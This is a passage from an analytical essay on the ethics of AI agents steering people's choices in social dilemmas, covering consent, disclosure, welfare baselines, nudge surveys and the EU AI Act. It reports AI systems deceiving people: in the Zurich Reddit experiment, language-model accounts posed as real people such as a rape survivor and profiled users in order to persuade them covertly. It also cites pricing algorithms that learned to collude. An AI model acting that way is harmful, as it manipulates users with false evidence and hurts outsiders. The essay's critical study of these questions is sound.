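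Feedback matters most when the agent is wrong about what is good for people. To correct someone's choice, the agent needs a standard for what the right choice was. The obvious standard is what the person would want after clearing up any confusion. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that people often have no stable ranking of their options for the agent to recover, which is one of the main findings of the research that inspired nudging.

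Laboratory games hide this problem because the experimenter defines welfare as money. A real fisher may also care about working alone or passing a boat on to a daughter. An agent that counts only the catch will steer that fisher badly, even while its measured results look excellent. A human adviser who makes this mistake misleads a few clients, but a single agent could mislead everyone it advises at the same time.

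### Testing the safeguards

#### Publicity

A common proposal is to steer people only in ways one could defend in public. A payment passes this test easily, and so does a default with an obvious purpose. An agent that secretly breaks promises fails, because its method depends on people not knowing about it. Milder methods can still work when disclosed, since people seem to respond to nudges about as much when told what is happening.

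The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes publishing a general policy from pointing out each use of it. A city could announce that traffic agents sometimes drive slowly to smooth out traffic waves, without labelling every car. People could then debate the policy, though a driver behind one of the cars wouldn't know it was an agent. Researchers who found that disclosure reduced cooperation made a similar proposal, that people agree in advance on when machines may hide what they are. Publishing only the general policy suits cases in which disclosing an individual use would spoil its effect, provided that the public debate happens.

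#### Consent

In a dilemma, asking each person for permission to steer them can recreate the original problem. Suppose an agent offers to steer the four players in the pot game. Anyone who accepts will give all 20 tokens, and anyone who refuses will give nothing. The table shows what you would earn.

| | The other three accept | The other three refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **You accept** | 32 | 8 |
| **You refuse** | 44 | 20 |

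A player who refuses the agent's steering earns 12 tokens more whatever the others do, so four selfish players will all refuse, even though each would rather have the agent steer all of them than none. The solution is to start the agent only if all four accept. Accepting then brings a player 32 tokens if the others accept too, and loses nothing if they don't. This gives every player a veto, which is reasonable in a group of four but would be impractical in a city. A large group would have to vote, and the agent would then steer the minority who had voted against it.

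Consent also has to be informed. Yeung argues that individual notice and consent don't settle whether hypernudges are legitimate. Someone who clicks "accept" can't know what the agent will later learn about them or how it will use that information.

#### A right to leave

McKee and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of dealing with a planner. In a dilemma, the effect depends on whether they also give up their share of the pot. Someone who escapes the steering but keeps a share is a free rider with 44 tokens. If leaving means giving up the share, the leaver keeps 20 tokens, and the three who stay divide the pot and still get 32 each. The leaver would also have received 32 by staying, so few people will leave just to keep their tokens, and those who do leave probably have a real objection.

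A right to leave works for a shared fund or a fenced fishing ground, but not for a flood wall, which protects everyone behind it whether or not they contributed. The right also means little to a driver if the agent runs the only platform where they can find work.

#### Explanation

Players in the pool game preferred the rule that researchers had explained to them, but that leaves open how much an agent has to explain. Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also describe the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. Smokers would have a complaint, though, if alcohol companies had bribed officials to require the warnings so that people would drink instead.

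So a workable standard is that people's reasonable guesses about an agent should be correct. A flood-game player might guess that an assistant that asks for more tokens is meant to help the group succeed, but might not guess that it had instructions to use guilt on people with the player's personality. The researchers would therefore have had to disclose those instructions. Explanations can also steer people. Researchers have altered the explanations that come with AI advice to push people toward decisions the researchers had chosen. Somebody who doesn't work for the agent's owner should therefore check that the explanation is true and doesn't leave out who loses.

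### Whose welfare counts

"Their own good" is ambiguous when the agent steers a group. Suppose the agent can bring about either of these outcomes in the four-player game, where everyone gets 20 if it does nothing.

| | Three of the players | The fourth player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome A** | 35 each | 15 | 120 |
| **Outcome B** | 28 each | 28 | 112 |

An agent that maximises the total picks A, which leaves the fourth player 5 worse off while the other three gain 45 between them. The three winners could compensate the fourth, which is one defence of choosing A. But unless the agent arranges the transfer, the fourth player still has 15 and can reasonably say that the steering wasn't for his or her good.

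The designer could forbid the agent to leave anyone worse off than before. That rules out A, but it also protects people who are already exploiting others, such as the lone free rider with 44 tokens. A fairer test compares each person's result with what they would get if nobody cooperated. The free rider would then have no complaint about ending with 32, because that baseline is 20. This test still permits both 28 for everyone and 21 for one player with far more for the rest, and people disagree about how much a larger total is worth.

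Cooperation between the players in a game can harm people outside it. When two companies agree to keep prices high, they are solving a prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other. If their profits follow the payoffs from the first section, the agreement raises their total from 34 to 60. But if the higher prices cost their customers 40, the companies and customers together are 14 worse off. An agent whose objective included only the two companies would help them collude and count the result as a gain of 26. The drivers who logged off together at the airport formed a small cartel of this kind.

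In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. The algorithms punished any price cut and then gradually returned to high prices.

Cooperation can harm outsiders even in the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name. The two prisoners do better if both stay silent, but if they are guilty, the public may prefer that they confess. An agent therefore shouldn't treat cooperation as good in itself. It has to consider whom the cooperation harms and weigh their interests, even if it never deals with them.

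### What people approve of

Surveys give some idea of which kinds of steering people would accept. In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein asked people in six countries about 15 nudges that a government might use. Majorities approved of most of them, including automatic enrolment in green energy with a right to opt out. But most people opposed a default that would have taken €50 from taxpayers for the Red Cross unless they objected. Since both defaults ask people to do something for others, respondents seem to have disliked the idea of losing money through inattention, rather than the idea of helping strangers. A form that starts at 20 tokens would make a selfish player lose money in the same way.

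William Hagman and colleagues found in 2015 that people in Sweden and the United States also accepted most nudges, but were less willing to accept those that served society than those that helped the person nudged. An agent in a social dilemma might therefore win more support by stressing what each person gains, but it would be deceiving people if it overstated that gain.

People's approval may also depend more on the goal than on the method. David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers (2017) showed people the same nudges with different political examples. People found a nudge more acceptable when it served a policy they liked or came from a politician they supported. So wide support in a survey for an agent that fights floods doesn't show whether people accept its techniques. To test that, researchers could ask the same people about an identical agent that works for their political opponents.

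None of these surveys asked people how they would feel about being targeted by a personalised agent. The respondents also knew about each nudge, because the question described it, so their answers can support an open policy but are poor evidence that people would accept a hidden one.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post well over a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users, thousands of whom learned in 2025 that they had been talking to hidden agents. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier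 posts. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

According to the draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. They told users in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Users were furious, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had earlier advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

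The researchers argued that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are, and that a realistic test was impossible if users knew about it. They also read each comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful. These are serious points, and people do come to that forum to have their minds changed. But the users agreed to hear arguments from other people with real experiences. A user moved by a survivor's story was responding to evidence that didn't exist. The influence was hidden and induced false beliefs, so it counts as manipulation on both Susser and colleagues' account and Noggle's, even if every argument in the comments was sound.

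The experiment also doesn't meet most of the safeguards. The researchers couldn't have announced it in advance without changing the result, nobody consented, and users couldn't leave an experiment they didn't know about. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. That method can't show how a live conversation would go, but researchers have since measured live persuasion in paid volunteers who knew they were in a study.

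### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar requirement of harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

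The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans aren't binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. According to the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The ban doesn't cover open persuasion that respects people's autonomy. A system that learns manipulative techniques during training can be banned even if nobody intended it to learn them, so the designer of a trial-and-error planner can't rely on good intentions as a defence.

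The harm threshold makes the law much narrower than the philosophical accounts. Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence wrongs people by undermining their autonomy, even when it benefits them. Under Article 5, an agent that secretly steered four people from 20 tokens to 32 would not have caused the kind of harm the ban requires. The ban would not cover the assistant in the flood game for the same reason, even though it used guilt. The Reddit experiment would be a hard case, because many users felt wronged but it would be difficult to show that changing their minds did them significant harm.

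Article 5 also covers harm to outsiders, at least as written. If an agent deceived shop owners into a price agreement that cost their customers heavily, the customers' losses could meet the threshold for harm. If the agent openly advised the owners to collude, it wouldn't have manipulated anyone, so Article 5 wouldn't apply and the customers would have to rely on competition law.
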